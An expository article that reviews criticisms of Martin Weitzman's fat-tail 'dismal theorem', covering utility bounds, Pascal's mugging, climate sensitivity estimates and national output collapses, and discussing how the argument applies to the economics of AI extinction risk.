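# Criticisms of Martin Weitzman's fat-tail argument as applied to AI and other new risks

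## Weitzman's argument and the premises it needs

The fat-tail argument concerns how economists should weigh catastrophes whose probability nobody can learn from experience. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman made it about global warming in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). It rests on a mathematical result he called the dismal theorem. Under certain assumptions, a remote chance of ruin can outweigh everything else in the calculation, including the discount rate, which climate economists had been arguing about for years. He thought the same reasoning might apply to a handful of other dangers, including "runaway computer systems". Critics have since disputed nearly every step. Most of them wrote about climate change, so how their objections apply to artificial intelligence (AI) largely has to be inferred.

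### Utility and tails

Cost-benefit analysis compares a policy's expected benefits with its costs in a common unit. Economists weight the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, where utility measures how much good a given level of consumption does people. Extra consumption does more good to the poor than to the rich. Economists usually express this with a constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) utility function, in which one number, η, sets how fast the value of extra consumption rises as consumption falls. If C is consumption as a multiple of today's, an extra unit is worth C^(−η) times what it is worth today. Weitzman takes η = 2 as plausible. An extra unit is then worth four times as much if consumption halves, and 10,000 times as much if it falls to a hundredth. This value grows without limit as C approaches zero.

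How much the worst outcomes matter depends on how quickly probability falls as outcomes get worse. It falls at least exponentially in a thin tail, such as that of the normal distribution (the bell curve), and more slowly in a fat tail, such as that of a power law. The lower a power law's Pareto exponent, the fatter its tail. In *An Economist Tries to Grapple with Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2011) compared a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed distribution for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide.

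| Warming of at least | Probability, power law | Probability, normal |
|---|---|---|
| 3°C | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4.5°C | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 6°C | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 10°C | 0.014 | 0.0000007 |
| 12°C | 0.008 | 0.0000000003 |

The two columns agree up to 4.5°C but differ by a factor of 20,000 at 10°C. An analyst who knows that the tail is thin can cut it off somewhere with almost no effect on the result, but can't assume the same of a fat tail.

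### How an unknown spread produces an infinite value

Weitzman's 2009 model has two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away. Present consumption is set to 1. Future consumption C, after all climate damage, is uncertain, and he works with its logarithm, Y = ln C. He asks how much consumption people would give up today for one extra guaranteed unit in the future. This amount is the expected value of β·e^(−ηY), where β discounts for the passage of time and η is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. He uses it as a stand-in for other measures of the cost of uncertainty, such as willingness to pay to eliminate it.

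If Y follows a normal distribution with a known mean μ and a known spread s, the average is finite and equals β·exp(−ημ + ½η²s²). Much of economics relies on formulas of this kind. When s is unknown, people face structural uncertainty, which means they don't know the parameters of the distribution itself, in addition to not knowing which outcome it will yield. They must estimate s from n past observations, which Weitzman loosely compares to the findings of n studies. They also start with a prior belief about s, which he makes proportional to s^(−k), where k is the strength of prior knowledge. He chooses this form because he thinks a decision should not depend on the units of measurement.

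Forecasting Y now means averaging over every spread the evidence leaves possible. Most of the weight goes to bell curves of about the right width, and a little goes to very wide ones. The mixture is a Student-t distribution. Near the centre it looks almost exactly like the normal curve, but far out the wide curves dominate, and the density falls only as a power of the distance, 1/|y|^(n+k). The value of an extra unit of consumption rises exponentially with the same distance, as e^(η|y|). An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the average value of that extra unit is infinite.

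No finite amount of data removes this infinity, as some arithmetic with Weitzman's formula shows (the example is not his). When the observed spread is small, the product of probability and marginal utility shrinks as consumption falls, then begins to grow at roughly (n + k)/η log units below the centre. With η = 2 and n + k = 10, this turning point is five log units down, where consumption is under 1% of its central level. With n + k = 100, it is fifty log units down, where consumption is too small to be meaningful. More data moves the turning point further out, but the product beyond it still adds up to infinity.

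A sample of ordinary observations contains few catastrophes or none, so it can make a very wide spread of outcomes look improbable but cannot rule one out. Weitzman's result holds for almost any shape of underlying distribution, not just the bell curve. The distribution can even have strict limits on how bad things can get, because those limits stretch with the scale, which is unknown.

### The floor under consumption

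Nobody would give up an infinite amount for one unit of future consumption, so Weitzman makes the answer finite by putting a floor D under consumption. D is the equivalent, for a society, of the level at which a person starves. To choose D, he needs to know how bad society's end would be, and he adapts a method economists use for personal risk. They infer the value of a statistical life (VSL) from what people will pay for a slightly lower chance of dying, and it is roughly a hundred times annual consumption per person. Weitzman's "VSL-like parameter" λ, the catastrophe value, is the rate at which a whole society would trade consumption for a lower chance of its own end.

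For η above 1, the floor D depends on λ through D = [1 + (η − 1)λ]^(−1/(η−1)). When η = 2, this reduces to D = 1/(1 + λ), so the floor is about 1% of present consumption if λ = 100 and about 0.1% if λ = 1,000. The floor also caps the value of an extra unit of consumption, at about 10,000 in the first case and about a million in the second. A tenfold change in λ therefore moves the cap a hundredfold, and Weitzman admits that nobody knows λ well.

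According to the dismal theorem, for any given n and k, the value today of one guaranteed unit of future consumption rises without limit as λ goes to infinity and the floor sinks towards zero.

In the opposite limit, where λ is fixed and evidence accumulates, the value settles at its true, finite level. In the arithmetic above, a floor at 1% of present consumption is less than five log units down. With n + k = 100, it would cut off the distribution long before the turning point, and the extreme tail would add next to nothing. Weitzman accepts this, writing that conventional analysis is sound where n + k is reasonably large relative to λ. He objects that no amount of evidence is enough for every λ, and that we have little idea which λ is right for a civilisation. The theorem alone therefore can't show that catastrophe dominates a particular decision. It gives a reason to suspect so where we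 know little and the stakes are very high, but showing it requires numerical estimates.

In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) replied to William Nordhaus, the economist whose climate model he was criticising. He called the infinity a formal way of saying that fat tails can swamp an analysis that leaves them out. He was less attached to the mathematics than his critics assumed, and thought other formal versions would make the same point.

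### What has to be true

Critics have gone after five premises.

Weitzman's argument requires a fat tail in the logarithm of consumption. A fat tail in temperature produces one only if damage rises steeply enough with temperature. Weitzman assumes for simplicity that log consumption falls linearly as temperature rises. The climate models of the time mostly divided consumption by 1 plus a multiple of the temperature change squared, so extreme heat reduced log consumption far less. He thought economists used that formula out of habit and preferred a steeper one, though he conceded that he could not prove it was better. For AI, there is no agreed formula linking a system's behaviour to the consumption of everyone alive. This is an inference, but it matters because the theorem is about consumption.

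Marginal utility must also rise without bound as consumption approaches zero. CRRA utility is a convenient choice, but any utility function works if its relative risk aversion stays above some positive number as consumption falls toward zero.

Weitzman's argument also requires a danger that could damage everything a society has at once. If a danger threatens only one part, the loss is limited to that part and the fatness of the tail matters little. Weitzman holds that climate change meets this condition even if physics limits how hot the planet can get, because nobody can say how much welfare the highest temperatures would destroy.

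The argument also requires weak prior knowledge. If the prior rules out very large spreads, or gives them a probability that falls faster than any power of s, the answer stays finite even as λ grows. Weitzman responds that the finite answer then depends on exactly how that probability falls.

Finally, the model covers only one catastrophe. A single variable, Y, represents all the uncertainty, which in the application comes entirely from the climate. A society that faces several fat-tailed dangers cannot give up most of its consumption to remove each one, and a remedy for one may create a fat-tailed risk of its own, a difficulty that Weitzman raised but did not resolve.

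### The numbers for climate

To show that the theorem might matter in practice, Weitzman estimated the probability of extreme warming. He took 22 studies of climate sensitivity cited by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 2007, gave them equal weight and averaged them. This gave about a 5% chance of a sensitivity above 7°C and about a 1% chance of one above 10°C.

He then added a feedback that most of those studies left out, the release of carbon and methane from warming soils and seabeds. Sensitivity equals 1.2°C divided by (1 − g), where g is the combined strength of all feedbacks, and he used an estimate from earlier work that these releases add 0.067 to g. This raises a sensitivity of 3°C only to about 3.6°C, but it raises 7°C to 11.5°C and 10°C to 22.6°C. He rounded down to a 5% chance of eventual warming above 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, over about two centuries,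 if the world tightened its policies only gradually.

He called these figures "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates" and denied that they rested on hard science. He also held that the crudeness helped his case, because in his framework vaguer tail probabilities are a reason for more concern. This is an uncomfortable feature of the argument, because a lack of good evidence counts in his favor until better evidence points to a thin tail, and a new technology starts with very little evidence of any kind.

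### Other catastrophes, and AI

Weitzman recognized that his argument might apply to risks other than climate change. He listed other "nightmare scenarios" that might be comparable at their worst: biotechnology, nanotechnology, asteroids, strangelets (hypothetical particles that some feared might convert ordinary matter into their own kind), pandemics, runaway computer systems and nuclear proliferation. Each might deserve its own application of the theorem. He distinguished them by the size of n + k, which measures how much we know from observation and prior understanding combined.

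Astronomers know enough from observation about orbits and past collisions to put the probability of a giant asteroid impact within two centuries thousands of times below Weitzman's 1% for a climate cataclysm. For genetically modified crops, he drew reassurance from prior understanding. Endless combinations of genes have already arisen in nature, and natural selection has kept very few, so a plant bred for human convenience is unlikely to overrun its wild relatives. He found neither kind of reassurance about the climate, because nobody has ever watched a planet receive so much greenhouse gas so fast. He admitted that his ranking of these risks was perhaps "little more than raw intuition".

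Weitzman did not apply this test to runaway computer systems, but his criteria appear to put AI on the same side as climate change. No one has observed an AI catastrophe on the scale that matters, and the failures people have observed are evidence about the middle of the distribution. People dispute whether some general principle makes an AI disaster implausible, as natural selection does for crops. Weitzman himself thought in 2009 that none of the other dangers was nearly as critical as climate change.

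Recent work on AI draws less on Weitzman than one might expect. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian minister, discusses him in one passage of a lecture on extinction risk, *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026). Leigh reports a calculation by the economist Charles Jones in which spending 1% of GDP a year to reduce the existential risk from AI can be worthwhile even if future generations count for nothing. In Jones's baseline case, the worthwhile spending is above 8% of GDP. Leigh remarks that the intuition "echoes" the dismal theorem, but that the result "does not rely on that theorem". Jones combines a modest probability of catastrophe with the value that living people place on their own lives, and this gives a large result without a fat tail. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) likewise asks what a benevolent planner would pay to avoid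 an AI takeover that ends in extinction, and finds that reducing the risk is worth the investment even when its probability is low.

*Dark Speculation*, by Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), is further removed from Weitzman's argument. They propose that one group should write detailed scenarios of AI disaster and that insurance underwriters should then estimate their probabilities and losses. They mention Weitzman once, citing his later work on climate tail risk to illustrate a field where established models already support statistical prediction. They argue that AI lacks even a list of the events that might occur. Unlike Weitzman, they assume that the average loss is finite, that the decision-maker is risk-neutral, and that the distribution of losses has a moment-generating function. Weitzman defines a fat-tailed distribution as one without such a function. In a footnote, they call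 it naive to assign an infinite loss to a single imagined event.

Carpenter and colleagues' point about the missing list still bears on the theorem, though they do not draw the connection. Weitzman's agents know which variable they are uncertain about and which family of curves describes it. They also have n observations of it, and lack only the spread. If the point about the list is right, an analyst of AI starts with less than that. The case for alarm may then be stronger than Weitzman's model implies, but the model does not describe the analyst's position, because it assumes n observations of the relevant quantity.

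## Unbounded losses and very small probabilities

The dismal theorem requires marginal utility, the value of an extra unit of consumption, to rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, illustrates the consequence with an asteroid. Suppose the asteroid has a tiny chance of wiping out all consumption, and society could deflect it for $10 trillion. With CRRA utility and η above 1, zero consumption is infinitely bad, so society should pay whether the chance is one in ten billion, one in 10^20 or one in 10^1,000,000. Nordhaus finds this unrealistic. People accept small risks of dying when removing them would cost too much, and he would likewise treat near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad.

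Antony Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, traces the problem to Karl Menger, who showed in 1934 that every unbounded utility function fails to give a finite expected utility for some gamble. Kenneth Arrow later showed that an ordinary risk-averse utility function gives a finite expected utility for any gamble with a finite average payoff, provided that utility has a lower bound. CRRA utility has a lower bound only when η is below 1. Weitzman sets η to 2, so Arrow's guarantee doesn't apply to his model.

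### Where the cap goes

In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Robert Pindyck (2010) examined what happens if marginal utility stops rising at some point. In his model, warming of T degrees divides consumption by 1 + T, so 10°C destroys 91% of it. With η = 2, an extra unit of consumption is worth (1 + T)² times as much as it is today. He compares a thin-tailed exponential distribution for warming this century, with a mean of 2°C, to a power law with a Pareto exponent of 4/3 and a mean of 3°C. Both give about a 10% chance of at least 4.5°C. Without a cap on marginal utility, its expected value is 13 under the exponential distribution and infinite under the power law.

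Pindyck then holds marginal utility constant above a chosen temperature. Both answers become finite, and the thin tail gives the higher one if the cap takes effect anywhere below nearly 10°C. If marginal utility triples at the cap before levelling off, the thin tail still gives the higher answer for caps up to 6°C. This is because moderate warming counts for more once the extremes are capped, and the thin-tailed exponential distribution makes it more likely, with a 22% chance of at least 3°C against 16% for the fat-tailed power law. A society could therefore have reason to spend more under the thin tail than under the fat one.

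The figures below follow from Pindyck's formulas. The last two rows extend his calculation to the caps that Weitzman's model implies.

| Marginal utility stops rising at | Its maximum (today = 1) | Expected value, exponential | Expected value, power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 36 | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10°C | 121 | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 15°C | 256 | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| 100°C | about 10,000 | 13.0 | 63 |
| 1,000°C | about 1 million | 13.0 | 298 |

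The temperatures in the last two rows are absurd, but they correspond to consumption at 1/101 and 1/1,001 of today's level, which are exactly Weitzman's floors for λ = 100 and λ = 1,000. Pindyck and Weitzman disagree mainly about where to set the cap. The fatness of the tail hardly matters if losses cannot go much beyond 90%, but if consumption can fall to Weitzman's floors, the fat tail multiplies the answer by about 5 or 23, depending on λ.

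In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011), Weitzman called the infinity "a side show". Anyone can remove it by changing the utility function or cutting off the distribution. This leaves a large finite number that depends on where the distribution is cut off, and he thought economists had no good way to choose that point. The power-law column supports his argument. In 2009 he had also answered Nordhaus's objection by pointing out that Nordhaus used CRRA utility in all of his own modelling, so if the function is unreliable at the extremes, Nordhaus's results there are unreliable too.

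Weitzman gave a rough example of how hard it is to set the bound. He valued a statistical life at $10 million, or 200 years of income at $50,000 a year. He then took a 1-in-20 chance of at least 10°C of warming and supposed, for the sake of argument, that this would mean the "death of humanity". Multiplying 200 years' income by 1/20 gives ten years' income per person. The figure should be lower because the event is centuries away, but higher, perhaps much higher, because all of humanity would die rather than one person. Weitzman admitted that the example had "many serious flaws", but he had no better way to set the number.

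### Which criticisms hold

Limiting how bad the physical outcome can get also removes the infinity. Christopher Costello and co-authors did this in 2010 by capping temperature change. Millner calls their cap ad hoc but suggests a physical reason for one. A more sensitive climate takes longer to heat up, so even an infinitely sensitive one would warm by only a finite amount by any given date.

He still doesn't think this defeats Weitzman's argument. The usual damage formulas leave people some consumption at any temperature, even at the boiling point of blood. If consumption reaches zero at some finite temperature, and there is any chance of reaching that temperature, expected welfare is minus infinity whenever η is at least 1, even without a fat tail.

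Millner also considers the complaint that the theorem is irrelevant to policy. The theorem concerns the value of one extra unit of future consumption. If the first unit has infinite value, society should set aside more than nothing, but the best amount could still be modest. Millner accepts this where society can transfer consumption to the future with certainty. Spending on climate policy, however, only changes the probabilities of different outcomes, so the expected loss can still be infinite. Suppose consumption falls as T^(−γ) at high temperatures and the probability density of warming falls as T^(−g). Expected utility is finite only if g > 1 + γ(η − 1). With γ = 2, as in Nordhaus's climate model, and g = 2, which Millner takes from a simple model of climate feedbacks, the condition fails for any η above 1.5. If spending cannot raise g, no amount of it makes the expected loss finite.

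Millner thinks only the criticism of the utility function survives. He tries a function with an extra parameter, ν, that keeps marginal utility finite at zero consumption and reduces to CRRA when ν = 0. In an example with η = 4 and a very fat tail, the value of a guaranteed unit of future consumption changes by a factor of about 100 million as ν goes from 0.001 to 1, but hardly changes as ν rises further. Millner concludes that a bound need not be arbitrary, because a reasonable value of ν above 1 gives a stable answer.

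To get an answer that doesn't depend on the bound, Millner has to assume that people are much less averse to ordinary risks than most economists think. In Millner's function, relative risk aversion equals C/(ν + C/η), which is below 1 at today's consumption whenever ν is 1 or more. Pindyck reports that economists in macroeconomics and finance would put it between 1.5 and 4. Weitzman's complaint therefore still has some force.

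Nordhaus argued that society's low spending on asteroid defence suggests people do not regard such catastrophes as infinitely bad. Millner raises a further difficulty with inferring the bound from behaviour in this way. He shows that even if every individual's utility is bounded, the sum across society may not be, because a tiny number of extremely cautious people can dominate it. This assumes there is no limit to how cautious people can be, which he concedes may be unreasonable.

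### What a society would pay

Weitzman's model gives a simple formula for how much depends on the bound. Suppose the only uncertainty is a probability q that everyone dies. With η = 2 and his floor under consumption, the utility of consuming C is 1 + λ − 1/C. This equals λ at today's consumption and zero at the floor, where society ends. Society will give up a share w of its consumption to remove the risk as long as the certain loss is no worse than the gamble. At the limit,

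1 + λ − 1/(1 − w) = (1 − q)λ,

which gives w = qλ/(1 + qλ). For a 0.5% risk, willingness to pay is 33% of consumption if λ = 100 and 83% if λ = 1,000. Weitzman published the second figure himself, without discounting for time.

| Probability of the end (q) | λ = 100 | λ = 1,000 | λ = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 0.00001% | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| One in a million | 0.01% | 0.1% | 50% |
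| 0.5% | 33% | 83% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 83% | 98% | over 99.9% |

Willingness to pay depends on q and λ only through their product. When qλ is small, willingness to pay is roughly qλ, so a tenfold error in λ produces a tenfold error in the result. When qλ is large, society is already offering most of what it has, so the amount can't rise much further. Changing η affects the results only modestly. Raising η to 3 with the same λ lowers the 83% to 70% and the 33% to 29%.

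If $10 trillion were a tenth of world consumption, the formula would require a λ of about 1.1 billion to justify paying that much to remove the asteroid's one-in-ten-billion risk. With λ in the hundreds or thousands, the payment would not be justified under Weitzman's model. Nordhaus's example is therefore an objection to letting λ go to infinity, as the theorem does, but an actual cost-benefit analysis doesn't have to do that.

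It is less clear what λ should include. Estimates based on the risks people take in their own lives leave out any value in humanity's survival. Millner points out that Weitzman and his critics implicitly judge a future by the average welfare of the people alive in it, which is an odd way to assess a catastrophe that may leave nobody alive. Someone who thinks the loss of all future generations counts in full could put λ in the millions or far higher, in which case the right-hand column of the table would apply.

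### Pascal's mugging

Weitzman argued that a policymaker who gives equal credence to a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed model should lean towards the fat-tailed one, because wrongly rejecting it would lead to much larger losses than wrongly rejecting the other. This is sensible when the two models are equally credible, but the same reasoning can favour a model that hardly anyone believes if the loss it describes is large enough.

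Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in a 2007 blog post. In his example, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magical powers to kill an unimaginably large number of people if he doesn't get it. The threat is almost certainly empty, but a few symbols can express a number large enough to outweigh any ordinary degree of disbelief. The philosopher Nick Bostrom retold the story in 2009 as a dialogue in which a mugger who has forgotten his weapon persuades Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising ever greater rewards.

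In the formula, the mugger chooses λ. Suppose his story has a one-in-a-billion chance of being true and λ is ten billion. Then qλ is 10, and society should hand over 91% of its consumption. If the listener objects, the mugger can make the stakes 100,000 times larger. Even if the new story is 1,000 times less likely, qλ rises to 1,000 and the share to 99.9%. He can keep raising the share this way as long as λ grows faster than q shrinks.

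A bound on utility stops him, because λ then has a maximum and a sufficiently improbable story is worth almost nothing. Millner cites a theorem by Graciela Chichilnisky showing that if utility has a bound, events of small enough probability cannot change which of two options is better. He concludes that even a very distant bound makes the dismal theorem irrelevant to choosing policies. But how small the probability must be depends on the bound. Eliminating a one-in-a-million risk is worth 0.1% of consumption if λ is 1,000, and half of consumption if λ is 1 million.

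Bounding utility also has an odd consequence, as Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*. Suppose someone can repeatedly swap a prize for a vastly better one that is very slightly less likely. Each swap looks like a good deal, but if each one cuts the probability by 0.1%, 50,000 of them leave less than one chance in 10^21 of winning anything. To avoid ending up there, a person must either turn down some swap, passing up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. A person with bounded utility turns down a swap, because near the bound even an enormous improvement in the prize adds almost no utility.

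Bradley Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. This deals with Pascal's mugger directly, but the result depends on how risks are divided up. A danger with a one-in-two-million chance of striking each day falls below a threshold of one in a million when assessed daily, but its chance of striking over a century is nearly 2%.

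Hayden Wilkinson (*In Defence of Fanaticism*, 2022) argues that a tiny chance of a sufficiently good outcome can be better than a modest good for certain, a conclusion most people find absurd. The argument rests on the implausible consequences of denying this. For example, people who deny it may find that their choice between two gambles today depends on how well life went in ancient Egypt, which neither gamble affects. Accepting it, however, leaves one with no principled reason to refuse a mugger who promises a large enough reward in exchange for one's wallet.

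Each of these positions has drawbacks, and the same dispute applies to the dismal theorem. Weitzman's floor on consumption bounds utility, but he declined to say where the bound lies, so his argument is still vulnerable to Pascal's mugging.

### Extinction by AI

The shape of the tail matters for climate because each further degree of warming is worse. If an AI system killed everyone, there would be no worse outcome for a fat tail to make more likely, so the result of the calculation would depend on q and λ and not on the tail's shape. This is an inference from Weitzman's model, but Pindyck similarly argues that insurance against a climate catastrophe can be worth buying without a fat tail, if its probability is significant and the benefit of avoiding it is large. AI disasters short of extinction vary in severity, so the shape of the tail still matters for those.

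If utility is unbounded, Nordhaus's objection is stronger for AI than for climate change. Any nonzero chance of extinction would then justify giving up nearly everything, even without Weitzman's statistics or a formula linking temperature to damage. An economist who wants to say anything useful about AI therefore has to put some bound on the loss.

Once the loss is bounded, whether the case for action is a Pascal's mugging depends on q, the probability of extinction. If q is one in a billion, λ would have to exceed 100 million to justify giving up even a tenth of consumption. If q is 5%, a λ of 10 is enough to justify giving up a third, and that is only a tenth of Weitzman's rough figure for a single person's life. Someone who dismisses AI risk as a Pascal's mugging is therefore claiming that its probability is very small, and needs to defend that claim. The claim is wrong if the estimates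 cited in Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* are even roughly right. Those estimates date from 2020 to 2022 and run from 5% to somewhat above 10% over various periods.

The mugging objection can return in another form, because the formula gives the value of removing the risk entirely and no real policy does that. Nordhaus notes that if nothing can prevent the very worst outcomes, they have no bearing on which policy to choose. A single research project might lower the risk from AI by one in a million, if it lowers it at all, and a sceptic could call the case for funding it a mugging too. But applying Monton's rule to each project separately could mean rejecting every project in a programme that as a whole would remove several percentage points of risk.

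### Paying for prevention without the mugging

Shulman and Thornley try to keep both the size of the loss and its probability within ordinary limits. They object to a common argument among longtermists, people particularly concerned with humanity's long-term future, that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. They think this argument demands too much, because it would justify extreme sacrifices now for minuscule reductions in risk. A government that followed it might build sealed underground colonies, pay researchers not to develop slightly risky technologies, and cut pensions and medical care to fund all this. Voters would not accept these policies. The objection concerns what democracies can adopt, and it leaves open whether the longtermists are right about the value of the future.

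Shulman and Thornley's alternative is the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already use for road safety and pollution. They consider a ten-year programme against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that costs less than $400 billion, and assume it lowers the chance of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points. An average American's risk of death then falls by at least 0.055 percentage points, which saves at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, it is still $646 billion. About 80% of the benefit goes to people already alive, so the benefits exceed the cost even if future generations count for nothing.

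They also argue that this approach would reduce existential risk almost as much as a longtermist policy would, because the best measures pass the ordinary test and later ones reduce the risk by less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen escapes and a 10% chance that an escape ends in existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research that halves the chance of an escape removes half a percentage point. An early-warning system that then halves the chance of an escape ending in catastrophe removes only a quarter of a point. For measures that mainly help the distant future, such as refuges for rebuilding civilisation, they would base spending on what citizens are willing to pay. An average of $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion.

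The weak point is the assumption that the programme would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend this as a low estimate and think 0.5 is more accurate, but the figure rests on judgement rather than measurement. On their cautious assumptions, the whole programme would not be worth its cost if it lowered the risk by less than about 0.06 points. The AI part has much more room for error. They estimate that it would cost up to $10 billion over the decade, and on the same assumptions it would be worth that if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about one in 65,000.

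## Estimating how fat the tail is

Whether remote outcomes dominate a decision also depends on how likely they are, which is partly a question of fact. Nordhaus classifies decisions by how the best policy changes as an analyst considers rarer events. In his example, an engineer decides how far a building code should keep houses from an earthquake fault, planning for the worst earthquake expected in 100 years, then 1,000, then 10,000. If the safe distance barely changes, Nordhaus calls the tail irrelevant. If the distance grows but eventually settles, he calls this weak tail dominance, and a best policy still exists. Under strong tail dominance, which the dismal theorem describes, the distance goes from 200 metres to 400 to 1,000 and never settles, so there is no best policy. Nordhaus looked for strong tail dominance in climate data and economic history, and concluded that nobody had yet found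 a clear case of it.

### Climate sensitivity

Weitzman estimated the probabilities of extreme warming by averaging 22 studies. Nordhaus objects that averaging the studies' 95th percentiles exaggerates the uncertainty. He imagines splitting 10,010 measurements of one quantity into a group of 10 and a group of 10,000. The 95th percentile of the estimated mean is 0.70 in the small group and 0.02 in the large one. Their average is 0.36, about 18 times the 95th percentile from the pooled measurements. One climate study reported an infinite 95th percentile, which would have made Weitzman's average infinite had he included it.

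Weitzman had answered an earlier version of this objection in 2009, arguing that pooling makes sense if the studies are repeated measurements within one correct model. But he thought most climate scientists saw them as rival models, any of which might be right, and in that case averaging their distributions is reasonable. He granted that the best way to combine them was unclear. Even if Nordhaus's reasoning cut the chance of a sensitivity above 6.4°C from 5% to 2%, Weitzman would still find a 2% chance disturbing.

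The disagreement is about whether the studies share their errors. Pooling studies averages out independent errors, but if every study leaves out the same feedback, they are all biased in the same direction, and pooling can't remove that bias.

Nordhaus also proposed a ceiling on climate sensitivity. Antarctic ice preserves a record of temperature and carbon dioxide over 400,000 years, and the two rise and fall together. Carbon dioxide warms the planet, but warming also releases carbon dioxide, so the slope of temperature against carbon dioxide overstates the effect of carbon dioxide alone and can serve as an upper bound. After adjusting for the stronger warming near the poles, Nordhaus gets 10.8°C per doubling, and he suggests cutting off the distribution at about 12°C, which would rule out strong tail dominance.

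Nordhaus's ceiling on temperature is uncertain because it assumes that feedbacks are no stronger outside the historical range of carbon dioxide levels than within it. Weitzman notes that carbon dioxide stayed between roughly 180 and 280 parts per million for 800,000 years and had passed 390 by 2011. The ceiling also limits only temperature, while Weitzman's theorem is about consumption. Conte and Kelly (2021) report in *Understanding the Improbable* that in the model of Costello and co-authors, willingness to pay stays at 3–5% of consumption for any ceiling between 20°C and 50°C. But that model assumes that 11°C of warming costs only 20% of GDP.

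Estimates of climate sensitivity have narrowed since Weitzman wrote. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged that the value was likely between 2°C and 4.5°C but did not exclude much higher values. Its 2021 assessment gave a very likely range of 2°C to 5°C, which leaves roughly a 5% chance of a value above 5°C. Weitzman had used a 5% chance of a value above 7°C.

The shape of the remaining tail is still unsettled. Conte and Kelly point out that researchers who use the modern temperature record have less than a century of data, while some feedbacks take centuries. Most studies also report only the 90th or 95th percentile, which can be high because the tail is fat or because a thin-tailed distribution is wide. Conte and Kelly knew of no study that had tested which was the case.

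### Collapses in national output

Nordhaus's most direct test uses economic history, since the theorem concerns consumption. He examined output per head in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, using 6,543 overlapping ten-year periods. Output fell by at least 15% in 11% of them and by more than half in 1.1%. Liberia had the worst collapse, losing 89% between 1984 and 1994. Wars and turmoil in the oil market caused most of the other steepest declines.

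He then fitted a power law to these declines. The Pareto exponent was 4.22 for all the disasters and 2.36 for declines of more than 70%. A separate set of disasters from 24 mostly rich countries gave 3.87.

The theorem holds only if the exponent is low enough, and the threshold depends on η. Nordhaus supposes that the probability density of consumption, c, is proportional to c^k near zero. Marginal utility is c^(−η), so expected marginal utility depends on the integral of c^(k−η), which is finite near zero only if η is below k + 1. He takes k = 3 as representative and concludes that the theorem would require η to be at least 4, which he considers higher than economists normally observe.

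That conclusion rests on two different definitions of the exponent. In the data, Nordhaus measures the slope of the cumulative distribution, which gives the share of disasters at least as bad as a given one. The k in his condition is the exponent of the density, which is one lower. If the same definition is used throughout, the answer is finite only if η is below the estimated exponent, so the threshold for an exponent of 3 is 3 rather than 4. This correction is an inference from the definitions in his 2010 draft. It matters because an η of 3 is well within Pindyck's reported range of 1.5 to 4. For the worst disasters the threshold is 2.36, with a standard error of 0.75, so it may not exceed Weitzman's η of 2. Nordhaus adds that the overlapping periods make his standard errors too small and that the observations at the far end of the tail all come from Liberia.

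The choice of curve is a more serious difficulty. Nordhaus fits a power law to consumption, while Weitzman derives one for the logarithm of consumption, a difference Nordhaus mentions. In logarithms, Nordhaus's curve falls exponentially, which makes it thin-tailed by Weitzman's standard. A high enough exponent therefore guarantees a finite answer with Nordhaus's curve, but no exponent is high enough to do so with Weitzman's.

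The following table compares the two curves, assuming that they agree for losses up to 90%, about what Liberia suffered. For each loss listed, it shows what share of the disasters beyond 90% are at least that bad. The first curve uses Nordhaus's exponent of 4.22, and the second uses Weitzman's formula with n + k = 10. This illustrative calculation comes from neither author.

| Loss of consumption | Value of an extra unit (η = 2) | Share, power law in consumption | Share, power law in its logarithm |
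|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | all | all |
| 99% | 10,000 | 1 in 17,000 | 1 in 500 |
| 99.99% | 100 million | 1 in 5 trillion | 1 in 260,000 |

In the last row, multiplying the value by the share gives about 0.00002 for the first curve and about 380 for the second. An analyst cannot tell from national output data which curve to use, because the two differ only beyond the worst case on record.

The sample has other limits as a guide to global catastrophe. Each country that collapsed could still trade with the rest of the world and receive aid from it. Output per head also doesn't count deaths. Nordhaus lists a Chinese flood in 1959 that killed two million people, after which output per head grew by about 6% over ten years. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, found no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies.

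### Fat tails inside climate models

In *Testing the Dismal Theorem* (2021), David Anthoff and Richard Tol looked for the fat tail in the results of three economic models of climate change that the US government had used. They ran each model (DICE, FUND and PAGE) 100,000 times with randomly drawn parameters. Each run produced a social cost of carbon, the damage done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. They estimated the Pareto exponent from the largest results. If the exponent is below 1, the expected social cost is infinite, and the average of the runs will never settle, however many are added.

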